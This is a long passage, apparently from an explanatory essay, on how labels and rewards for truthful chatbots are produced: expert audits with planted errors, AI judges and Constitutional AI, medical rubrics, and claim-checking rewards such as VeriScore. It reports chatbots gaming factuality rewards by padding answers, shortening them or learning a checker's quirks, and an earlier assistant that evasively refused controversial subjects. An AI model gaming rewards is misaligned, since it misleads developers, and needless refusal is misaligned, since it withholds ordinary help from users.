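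The experts judged whether the wider literature supported each of about 40 sentences per report. The researchers favoured sentences that were central to the report or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and the experts knew they would receive full pay only if they passed a hidden test.

That test consisted of 143 claims with known answers, mixed in among the 621 the experts had to judge. The researchers made 120 of them by putting an error into a real sentence. One error swapped two papers, crediting each with the other's finding. Another changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells in soil to one in every 300. A third turned persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores into the primary factor. This method takes little work, because the researchers needed to confirm only that their change had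 made the sentence wrong. The true claims were narrow statements with a citation, which a language model and then a person checked against the source. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims, the experts accepted 99.3 per cent of the official answers.

Working alone, the experts got 60.8 per cent right.

The mix of claims affects how to interpret the experts' score of 60.8 per cent. The design called for one supported claim to every four unsupported ones, and the final counts were 23 and 120. Someone who marked every hidden claim "unsupported" without reading it would therefore have scored 84 per cent. The experts scored lower because they accepted many of the planted errors. They made 87 correct judgements and 56 mistakes, so even if they misjudged all 23 supported claims, they accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors.

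Yet the score doesn't mean that experts misjudge four in ten of the claims they ordinarily meet. Consider an expert who accepts all 23 true claims and catches 64 of the 120 false ones, which also gives 87 out of 143. Among the claims in the test set that nobody had altered, 27 per cent were unsupported. On that mix, the same expert would be right about 87 per cent of the time:

0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (64/120) ≈ 0.87

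The expert would still be missing nearly half the errors, and for training a truthful chatbot that is the more important figure.

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' job. An AI verifier checked the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the recorded label it submitted its own verdict with evidence. The expert compared the two cases and changed the label only if the verifier's was stronger. The experts did not know how good the verifier was, and had instructions to expect mistakes on both sides. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4 per cent after this first audit. Two more audits with stronger verifiers took it to 85.3 and then 90.9 per cent. (The "four rounds" in the paper include the one in which the experts worked alone.)

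The first audit is the most revealing, because the published percentages show who was right before it and after. Converted into numbers of claims, they are:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and verifier both right | 64 | 64 |
| Expert wrong, verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Expert right, verifier wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Expert and verifier both wrong | 16 | 0 |

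In the 63 cases where only one side was right, the experts ended with the right answer 51 times, or 81 per cent. Always siding with the verifier would have given the right answer 40 times, so the experts weren't simply deferring to it. The verifier alone was right on 73 per cent of the hidden claims, so the audited labels were more accurate than either the expert or the verifier alone.

The audits also took less of the experts' time than the first pass. The number of claims needing an expert's attention fell from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182, and the three audits together took 34.5 per cent of their total time.

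This is the best evidence for keeping specialists at the centre of the process, particularly for settling disputes. The experts were much better at comparing two arguments about a sentence that someone had already singled out than at finding errors in a long report, where they had to suspect one sentence among hundreds and then locate the paper that contradicted it. The study had no group that spent the same extra hours rechecking claims without AI, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. The planted errors may also have suited the verifiers, since a search can expose a swapped citation more easily than a subtle misjudgement of a whole field.

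AI auditors also did well, which is a harder problem for the human-centred view. When Huang and colleagues had one verifier settle disputes with another, the result was better than the audited verifier's alone in every pairing. It made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker verifier did the auditing. The results seemed to be limited by the evidence the two had gathered between them.

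### Errors that no verifier disputes

The last row of the table covers the 16 claims on which the expert and the verifier had made the same mistake. The audit corrected none of them. This follows almost directly from the procedure, which sends a claim back to the expert only when the verifier disagrees with its label.

Agreement was therefore a poor sign that the label on one of these claims was correct. The expert and the first verifier agreed on 80 of the 143, and they were both wrong on 16 of those, or one in five. The rate would be lower among ordinary claims, because fewer of them are false. Stronger verifiers later exposed some of the shared mistakes. Only 13 hidden claims still had the wrong label after the final audit, so at least three of the 16 must have been corrected. But those corrections depended on better machines. An error that every available verifier accepts will stay in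 the data, however capable the auditor. CriticGPT's contractors would probably have left it there too, since they seldom added comments of their own.

A developer can at least measure this blind spot by giving a random sample of undisputed claims to a fresh specialist who sees neither verdict. Hiding the verdicts matters because, in DeepFact's pilot work, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. Finding the right specialist is also hard. In the same pilot, someone who worked on training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate when checking a report about language models that retrieve documents. Huang and colleagues plan to keep planting hidden errors and to call the experts back once AI-driven revisions have changed about 5 per cent of the labels. Planted errors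 cost less than a blind recheck, but they test only for the kinds of mistake the researchers thought to plant.

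## The case for AI judges and written criteria

DeepFact's specialists did their best work after someone else had picked out the sentence to check. Supporters of AI judges would change the specialist's job further by having people write down what a good answer must contain and having a language model compare each answer with that standard.

A written standard can be reused on later answers, including those from the next version of the chatbot, whereas a preference label only compares two answers, and the chatbot soon stops writing answers like them. People can also read a written standard and correct it. When InstructGPT hedged too much, OpenAI's researchers could only suspect that labellers had over-rewarded humility. If the cause had been an over-broad written rule, they could have found it by reading the rule and fixed it by editing a sentence. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) make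 a similar case in *Constitutional AI* for the method they developed at Anthropic. They argue that nobody can summarise what a model learns from tens of thousands of labels, and that a developer normally has to collect new labels when its aims change.

### Replacing the labeller's verdict

Bai and colleagues set out to make Anthropic's assistant less evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded an earlier version for evasive replies to harmful requests, and it often refused to discuss controversial subjects at all. The new method used about ten written principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. First, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. In one example, the model recommended an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then noted that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and advised against it in the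 revision. The researchers trained the model on such revisions.

They then replaced the labellers' comparisons with AI feedback, which works as follows:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A judge model receives the prompt, both answers and a written principle, along with a question about which answer fits the principle better.
3. The probabilities that the judge assigns to the two choices become a preference label.
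4. Many such labels train a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers as in ordinary RLHF.

Anthropic used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels of harm. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the people who produced the older labels had rewarded evasion.

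Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran a more direct test at Google. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels for the same datasets. Because an AI judge can favour an answer merely for its position, they asked for each verdict twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time, and took the average. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 70 per cent chance of being better when A comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The label is then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits this label exactly will score A higher by

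ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points

Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the human-trained model's 50 per cent of the time, and its replies in helpful conversations 52 per cent of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. On prompts likely to draw out harmful replies, evaluators rated 88 per cent of the AI-trained model's answers harmless, against 76 per cent for the human-trained model and 64 per cent for the model before either kind of training. These results measure what evaluators liked or thought safe. For the summaries, the AI judge was also given the original post, so it needed little outside knowledge.

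The judge can also supply the reward directly, by rating each new answer from 1 to 10 while the chatbot trains. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. This removes the need for a reward model, which would have to extrapolate from an earlier chatbot's answers. Evaluators compared summaries from a chatbot trained this way with summaries from one trained using a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size. They preferred the directly trained chatbot's summaries 60 per cent of the time.

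AI judges are far cheaper than people. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67, using 2023 prices for GPT-4 and for Google's labelling service. At those rates, the six million ratings in the earlier illustration would cost $360,000 from a model and about $4 million from people, although longer answers would raise both costs. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI labelling was 100 to 1,000 times cheaper for its own tasks. However, the six-cent price does not include any research. If the model cannot already give the right dose of a medicine, a principle about being honest will not enable it to do so.

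### Putting the knowledge into the criteria

A rubric for a chatbot is a list of written criteria for one prompt. A judge checks each criterion separately, and a program combines the results into a score. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays consistently. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the smallest criteria as yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides whether an answer does something instead of how well it does it. Specialists may write the criteria themselves or edit a model's draft. A model can also write them alone, preferably with an expert's answer to work from.

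Suppose a user says that her father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. A pharmacist might write these four criteria, with the points showing how much each matters:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist before he takes any | 6 | Yes | Yes |
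| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 4 | No | Yes |
| Says that taking ibuprofen with food makes the combination safe | −8 | No | Yes |

The last criterion describes a fault, so an answer earns its points by avoiding it. In the formula that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the score is

(points for good qualities present + points for faults avoided)/(all points, ignoring minus signs)

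Answer A scores (10 + 6 + 8)/28, or about 0.86. Answer B scores (10 + 6 + 4)/28, or about 0.71. A hurried labeller might well prefer B, which is more thorough and sounds more reassuring. The judge can mark B down without any knowledge of pharmacology, because the pharmacist has already decided that the statement about food is wrong and the judge only has to detect it in B.

Other schemes subtract points for faults and divide only by the positive points available, which gives 16/20 = 0.80 for A and 12/20 = 0.60 for B. Both methods rank answers to the same question in the same order, since each depends on points earned minus points lost. But an empty reply would score 0.29 under the first formula, for avoiding the fault, and 0 under the second.

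In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a Scale AI study, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating. This worked better in their main tests than a fixed sum of the scores for each criterion, but it makes a low score harder to trace to a particular fault.

### HealthBench and training on rubrics

The best-known rubrics come from HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median conversation has 11 criteria and that GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets them. The physicians' points can be positive or negative, as in the example. Some criteria recur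 across conversations, including 34 that several physicians agreed on for critical behaviour such as sending a patient to emergency care.

HealthBench was created as a test, but its criteria can also serve as a reward signal. Gunjal and colleagues trained small models on 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The table shows the models' percentage scores, grouped by what the judge saw during training.

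| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The physicians' rubrics did much better than an unaided overall rating, but no better than rubrics a model derived from a good reference answer. This suggests that the expert's knowledge matters more than who writes the rubric. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, both supplied the rewards and marked the health answers in the main experiments, so some of the improvement there may reflect that model's biases. But training on rubrics also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, by up to 7 per cent relative to training on the judge's unaided ratings.

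Later gains have been larger. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports that training on rubrics and preferences raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's hardest 1,000 conversations by 32.68 points, to 38.98. Two experts each rated 99.3 per cent of the paper's criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86 per cent of those written by a single generator. The model's GPQA-Diamond score also rose by 17.41 points, so it had learned more than how to score well with a judge of health answers.

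Rubrics take a lot of work to write from scratch. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, Zheng and colleagues report that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. A case with its rubric takes about as long as one or two of the fully researched comparisons in the earlier illustration, but the rubric can then score any number of answers. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot wrote 16 answers each time it was given a prompt.

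Editing a drafted rubric is quicker than writing one. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots. One physician suggested changes and another had to approve the result, with up to three rounds of revision. The physicians' work cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per question. Training on these rubrics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest HealthBench conversations from 5.2 to 22.9 per cent. However, the physicians spent only 632 hours in total, or 5.4 minutes per question shared between at least two of them. That is enough time to notice a missing warning but not to look much up.

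### How far one standard can reach

Writing a separate rubric for every question would be a large project, even at $2.16 each, so researchers have looked for criteria that apply to many questions. Lyu and colleagues condensed their rubrics into 119 principles, sorted by the urgency of the problem, the uncertainty about it, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 then selected the relevant principles for 16,872 further questions and turned them into rubrics, without a physician working on each one.

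Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, reduced a demanding part of HealthBench to 29 criteria. A model picks the criteria that suit each prompt, so that a rule about the layout of clinical notes does not affect an answer about a rash. They report that training on these criteria gave results competitive with training on the physicians' original ones. Gunjal and colleagues, by contrast, tried applying one fixed list of general criteria to every question. The model did worse than with rubrics written for each question, because the list missed what particular questions required.

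General principles are a promising way to cover varied questions, but they lose some of what made rubrics useful for checking facts. A principle such as "state what cannot be known without an examination" applies to thousands of medical questions, but it doesn't tell the judge that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. The more general the criteria, the more facts the judge has to supply itself.

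A detailed rubric has gaps too, since its author can't foresee every false statement an answer might contain. It may also require more than a sensible person would write. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the *ClinConsensus* questions, other physicians found that the answers met only 34 per cent of the criteria on average. A chatbot that scores higher than the physicians has met more of the criteria, but it isn't necessarily a better doctor. A chatbot in training may also learn to satisfy a criterion's wording without serving its purpose.

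### AI judges compared with crowds

The case for AI judges depends on whether a model can apply written criteria at least as well as the people it replaces. Recent comparisons with crowdworkers suggest that it often can.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots help users keep control of their own decisions and learning. The main judge, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, starts each answer at 10 points and makes deductions from a written list. For example, if a student asks for guidance without the solution, an answer loses 7 points for giving the solution and 4 for asking no guiding questions. For comparison, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with about five people per answer, using materials as similar as possible to o3's.

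The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the crowd's average score, and 0.320 between an individual crowdworker and the average of the others. A developer trying to predict the crowd's average verdict would therefore do better to use o3 than one more crowdworker. This does not show that o3 is better than a panel of five. When Sturgeon and colleagues read cases where o3 and the crowd differed, they tended to agree with o3, though they had also designed the test.

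Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared models with more attentive people. The three researchers, all doctoral students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, for example by deciding whether a text used moral rhetoric. Thirteen language models followed the same written instructions. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the students. A group of 165 crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

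For one task with vague instructions, the students added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that level. This directly supports spending people's time on standards, because one rewrite improved the labels of both people and capable models. But it was only one task, and the students were rereading texts they had already labelled, under rules they had written themselves. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Sorting political texts into two categories is also simpler than judging a page of advice.

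### Why agreement is not accuracy

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a person give different labels, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the instructions may allow both readings. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct either, since a model that has learned from human writing may well share a popular misconception with the labellers who test it.

Agreement with crowdworkers can be a badly misleading measure of an AI judge. In the assertive answers that Hosking and colleagues tested, crowdworkers reported far fewer errors than the researchers did. If the researchers were right, an AI judge that matched the crowdworkers perfectly would miss at least nine in ten of the faulty answers. A judge that caught every error would disagree with the crowdworkers on at least 22 per cent of the assertive answers, and a developer who used the crowdworkers' labels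 as the answer key would count each of those correct verdicts as a mistake.

Nahum and colleagues checked the labels in four datasets that record whether a short text is consistent with a source passage. They had four language models relabel 640 examples. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the example without seeing the label or the verdict. They found that between 6 and 21 per cent of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The reviewers sided with the models in a little under half of the disagreements, but in more than two thirds of those where the models' confidence exceeded 95 per cent.

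The prompt gave the models the passage that settled each question, an advantage that a judge of open-ended answers often lacks. The researchers also accepted every original label that the models did not dispute, so the method, like DeepFact, misses any labelling error that the models agree with.

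## The case for checking claims against sources

Nahum and colleagues' models were given the source when they judged whether a short text was consistent with it. People don't attach a source to an ordinary question about tenancy law or ibuprofen, but a page that answers the question often exists, and supporters of claim checks propose having a program find it. A claim check splits an answer into single factual claims and tests each against retrieved sources. Training can then use the result as a reward signal.

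The case for checking claims against sources is that a claim's truth doesn't depend on how much people like the answer. Labellers and AI judges can both reward a confident error, but the correct dose in a drug reference stays the same however warm the answer sounds. Anyone who doubts a verdict can also read the source used to reach it.

Training on general approval can increase errors. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, using an AI judge that rated the overall quality of its answers from 0 to 10. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. When they instead rewarded the model for the share of its claims supported by retrieved pages, the figure fell to 40.6 per cent. In one answer, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 points.

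People can also check claims against sources, but they take much longer than a program, which can check a whole answer in seconds. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) reports that checking and correcting a 120-word answer without special software took about an hour and a half. If that answer contained seven checkable claims, the average in the dataset, each claim took about 13 minutes, close to the 15 minutes assumed in the earlier illustration.

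### One answer, claim by claim

Suppose a user asks who built the Statue of Liberty, and a chatbot replies: "The French sculptor Frédéric Auguste Bartholdi designed it and modelled its face on his mother. Gustave Eiffel designed its iron frame. It opened in 1886 on Ellis Island, and it is still New York's finest monument."

A language model first splits the reply into claims that make sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with "the Statue of Liberty". It leaves out opinions, such as the remark about the finest monument, because no source can settle them. The program then searches for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with the search results.

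| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The French sculptor Bartholdi designed the statue | Sources agree | Supported |
| Bartholdi modelled the statue's face on his mother | Sources disagree | Unsupported |
| Eiffel designed the statue's iron frame | Sources agree | Supported |
| The statue opened in 1886 | Sources agree | Supported |
| The statue stands on Ellis Island | It stands on nearby Liberty Island | Unsupported |

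The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims with support (3/5, or 60 per cent). The verdicts also show a developer which sentences to correct, which a single preference between two answers can't do.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into a widely used measure. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into claims, typically between 26 and 41, and others checked the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent overall, and its score fell from 80 to 16 per cent as the subjects became more obscure. Perplexity, which had a search engine, scored 71 per cent. Its citations did not indicate accuracy, since it attached them to 36.0 per cent of its supported sentences and 37.6 per cent of its unsupported ones.

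The human checks cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. For each system, the best variant came within 2 percentage points of the human score. It was less reliable on individual claims, but some of its mistakes cancelled out in the average. These mistakes do little harm when the scores are used to compare systems. When the scores are used in training, random mistakes add noise, but if the checker consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the chatbot learns to write such claims.

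SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with repeated Google searches. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE cost about a twentieth as much as human checkers. On roughly 16,000 claims, it agreed with crowdworkers 72 per cent of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If that sample was typical, the crowdworkers were right in at most 24 per cent of disagreements, so SAFE was more accurate overall by at least

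0.28 × (0.76 − 0.24) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points. DeepMind's paper described this as "superhuman" performance. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of inflated claims about AI, objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The objection is sound, because the test did not include professional fact-checkers. Nor do the disagreements reveal how often SAFE and the crowdworkers made the same mistake, a blind spot that also affected the specialists checking research reports in DeepFact.

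Both methods can distort a score by checking things that aren't worth checking. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim, and split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that a source could confirm, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93 per cent of the time.

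Song and colleagues also had people judge 320 claims from the search results alone. The results supported 176 claims (55 per cent), contradicted nine (2.8 per cent) and left 135 (about 42 per cent) undecided. For seven of the undecided claims, some results supported the claim and others contradicted it. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines the contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported". When a paper that uses VeriScore reports fewer hallucinations (statements that a model has made up), it means that the model made fewer statements that a quick search couldn't support, and some of those statements may have been true.

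### A reward for long factual answers

A chatbot can achieve perfect precision by stating fifty correct facts, but stating one and stopping is much easier. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study first released in August 2025, reports that training for precision alone can therefore teach a model to give short answers with little detail. The researchers saw a mild form of this when they trained a model to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers to each question, and the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

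Rewarding detail as well as precision creates another loophole, because a model can score well by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reply was precise and detailed, but little of it was about Wildes.

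Their reward therefore has three terms. If T is the number of claims in an answer and F the number that VeriScore finds supported, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The second term rewards detail, with a natural logarithm so that each extra true claim adds less than the one before. For the third term, an AI judge compares the answer with one from the original model. This comparison should penalise replies like the one about Wildes. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and overall quality count. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

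The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer. Training used four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, or 16,000 checks, which would have taken 22 days if run one after another. The researchers cut the average to under five seconds by processing each answer's sentences, searches and claims in parallel. At five seconds each, the same 16,000 checks take 22 hours.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and tested it without a search engine on six sets of factual questions. The table shows results before and after training. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

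| Benchmark | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |
| Average | 45.0 → 68.1 | 23.5 → 29.0 | 54.4 |

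The hallucination rate, measured as the share of unsupported claims, fell by 23.1 points on average, and detail rose by 23 per cent. Precision improved greatly on every benchmark, while detail barely increased on LongFact and FAVA but more than doubled on Factory-Hard. Another method, which learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, reached nearly the same precision, 67.8 per cent, but its answers won only 37.8 per cent of comparisons.

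VeriScore was used both to compute the training reward and to score the final result, although the final test used the original version, which runs on different models. The researchers did not have people check the answers, citing the cost. They acknowledge that a model trained this way may pick up the quirks of its checker.

### Choosing the weight on detail

Those headline results came from a model trained with λ = 0, so the reward had no separate term for detail. A worked example shows how a larger weight can go wrong. Suppose λ = 0.1 and two answers are equal on the third term. One makes 10 claims, all true. The other makes 50, of which 40 are true. Assuming the checker makes no mistakes, they score

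10/11 + 0.1 × log 11 ≈ 1.149

40/51 + 0.1 × log 41 ≈ 1.156

The answer with ten false claims scores higher. The order reverses once λ falls below about 0.095, and at λ = 0.01 the accurate answer scores 0.933 to the other's 0.821.

In effect, λ determines how sure a chatbot should be before it adds another claim. When an answer has ten claims, all true, adding an eleventh raises the expected reward only if its chance of being true exceeds 91 per cent at λ = 0, 90 per cent at λ = 0.01 or 82 per cent at λ = 0.1. When 40 of an answer's 50 claims are true, the threshold at λ = 0.1 falls to 70 per cent, so the reward favours adding less certain claims to an answer that already has errors. A guess that is 82 per cent likely to be right might be welcome in a list of an actor's films, but it would be reckless in a list of drug doses. No single λ suits both, which is a reason to keep it small or to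 set it separately for different kinds of question.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried several settings, with these average results:

| λ | μ | Claims supported (%) | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
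| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1, with μ fixed at 0.1, added about 15 supported claims and about six unsupported ones to the average answer. Precision barely changed, so a developer who looked only at precision would have missed the extra unsupported claims. The win rate also fell below half.

In the second row, precision was the only reward, yet answers contained more supported claims than before. Training for precision therefore risks short answers but doesn't always produce them. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because a single true claim scores only 1/2 while fifty true claims score 50/51. The win rate suffered, apparently because some of the facts had little to do with the question. The third row has the best precision and the second-best detail but the worst win rate, because the model padded its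 answers with correct generalities. Only the comparison by an AI judge kept the answers useful, so even this reward for truth relies partly on a judgement of preference.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues propose a reward based on a checker that compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so the answer with ten false claims would get 0 if the checker detected even one of them. Checking was two to four times faster than with VeriScore because the checker doesn't split the answer into claims.

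This reward reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, slightly better than the 40.6 per cent from the VeriScore reward. The average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6 to 27.6 per cent, largely because the model learned to say "I don't know". In a test of general helpfulness, the model's score barely changed with this reward (54.7 to 53.9) but fell to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. The VeriScore reward, as described, does not include Meta's comparison with a reference answer, which may explain much of the drop.

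An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 98 per cent chance of being true, an answer with 10 claims has an 82 per cent chance of being free of errors, but one with 50 claims has only a 36 per cent chance. The safest policy is to say nothing definite. When the KL penalty, which keeps a chatbot close to its starting model, was weak, the model started writing very brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this.

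The two rewards also differ on claims that the search neither supports nor contradicts, which make up about 40 per cent of claims in Song and colleagues' sample. VeriScore gives these claims no credit, which discourages a chatbot from stating obscure truths. The all-or-nothing reward does not penalise them, so a chatbot can invent things that nobody has written about. The final tests by Chen, Asai and colleagues counted unsupported claims as incorrect, so the model had not simply switched to inventions of this kind.

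A later comparison is less favourable to both rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with each reward and scored them on a combination of precision and detail. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with the all-or-nothing one. Qwen3-8B barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 and 65.8 respectively, and a smaller Qwen model got slightly worse with both. Luo and colleagues were testing a competing method and may have tuned these rewards less carefully than their inventors did, but their results suggest that the large improvements depend on the model and the measure.

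### Checking before training instead of during it

Searching the web for every answer is expensive, so some researchers search in advance. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu had a model answer each training question eight times. They checked the claims in those answers against a copy of Wikipedia and kept the important supported ones as a checklist. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a new claim is true.

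No searches take place once reinforcement learning begins. If a checklist has ten facts and an answer states six correctly, gets one wrong and omits three, it scores 6/10 for coverage and 6/7 for accuracy. Because coverage counts directly, the chatbot can't earn full marks by saying little. The small model scores the answer's claims for truthfulness, including those the checklist doesn't cover. Li and colleagues report that this method balances precision and coverage better than rewards based on FActScore, which consistently raised precision but reduced coverage.

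A checklist made from a model's own answers contains only facts that the model could already state. The small truthfulness model, like any other reward model, has no source against which to check an unfamiliar claim. This approach is therefore better at getting a chatbot to state facts it can already produce than at catching new errors.

### Verifiers trained for the job

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all follow a fixed procedure. In 2026, researchers began to train a single model to decide what to look up and when to stop. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained one on 1,447 worked examples. The model groups related claims, judges familiar ones without searching, looks up the doubtful groups and keeps short notes on what it finds. It needs about 3 searches per answer, compared with 19 for VeriScore and 107 for SAFE.

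For training a truthful chatbot, the most important measure is how often a verifier passes a claim it should have rejected. On a human-annotated test, SAFE passed 65.6 per cent of unsupported claims, VeriScore 50.3 per cent, FActScore 47.4 per cent and EAVer 35.9 per cent. SAFE's figure is further reason to doubt the description "superhuman". Searching did not guarantee a better result. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.1 per cent without searching, fewer than the three older methods, which ran on the weaker GPT-4.1.

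EAVer was least accurate on claims about which it was moderately confident. It judged 67.3 per cent of these correctly, compared with 80.4 per cent of claims about which it had low confidence. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a broad search returns pages containing both years. Searches for obscure names and technical terms are narrower and return more relevant pages.

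Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained a verifier that gives a single claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. This avoids treating a disputed claim as false. Its accuracy averaged 70.4 per cent across six test sets. It reached 89.9 per cent on claims from scientific papers and 86.9 per cent on claims about numbers and dates, but only 57.3 per cent on health claims and 47.2 per cent on climate claims. The verifier was not trained on the health or climate sets. GPT-5.4 also scored low on the health claims, with 61.5 per cent without a search tool and 55.9 per cent with one.

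### Claims that a search cannot settle

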